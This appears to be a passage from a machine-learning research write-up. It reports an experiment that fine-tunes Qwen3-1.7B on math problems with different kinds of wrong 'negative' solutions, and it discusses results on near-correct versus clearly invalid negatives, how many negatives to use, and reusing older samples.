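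The experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B on 16,254 mathematics problems. Each problem kept the same two correct solutions from a 32-billion-parameter model across comparisons, and the researchers added one wrong solution from that model. They manually separated near-correct solutions, which contain a localized error, from those with clearly invalid reasoning. They separately compared wrong answers that the checking program could parse with responses it could not. Both scores in the table are averages over four mathematics benchmarks, with 32 attempts at each problem.

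| Added negative | Average accuracy | At least one correct attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.16 | 66.69 |
| Unreadable answer | 43.19 | 66.59 |
| Readable but wrong answer | 44.80 | 68.91 |
| Clearly invalid reasoning | 42.64 | 62.66 |
| Near-correct reasoning | 45.18 | 70.61 |

On every benchmark, near-correct negatives improved both scores and clearly invalid ones lowered both. The effect is surprisingly large given that each problem also had 24 responses from the reference model and 16 from the model in training, many of them wrong. The comparison used one random seed, but in the main experiments, which used one negative of mixed type, average accuracy varied by only about 0.02 points between seeds.

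This experiment comes closest to testing negative type alone, since the correct solutions and training settings stayed fixed. It supports the theory that distant negatives carry little useful information. It doesn't show that near-correct negatives are safe for DPO, where much of the update cancels if the two responses have similar representations. Here each response has its own target, so a near-copy can't cancel the chosen response's update in the same way, although the two updates can still conflict through shared parameters.

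More negatives were not always better. With the two correct solutions fixed, adding one wrong solution of mixed type raised average accuracy from 43.16 to 44.56, but adding a second lowered it to 44.11. When Cheng and colleagues instead fixed the total at three solutions, using one wrong solution worked best, and three wrong solutions did worse than three correct ones.

With the same loss, old samples also helped. Keeping only the latest round of the model's responses gave an average of 43.07, compared with 43.60 for 16 rounds and 44.56 for all rounds, with the same number of training steps. Lanchantin and colleagues found that models performed much worse when the samples were never refreshed, but these runs kept adding new responses while retaining the old ones.
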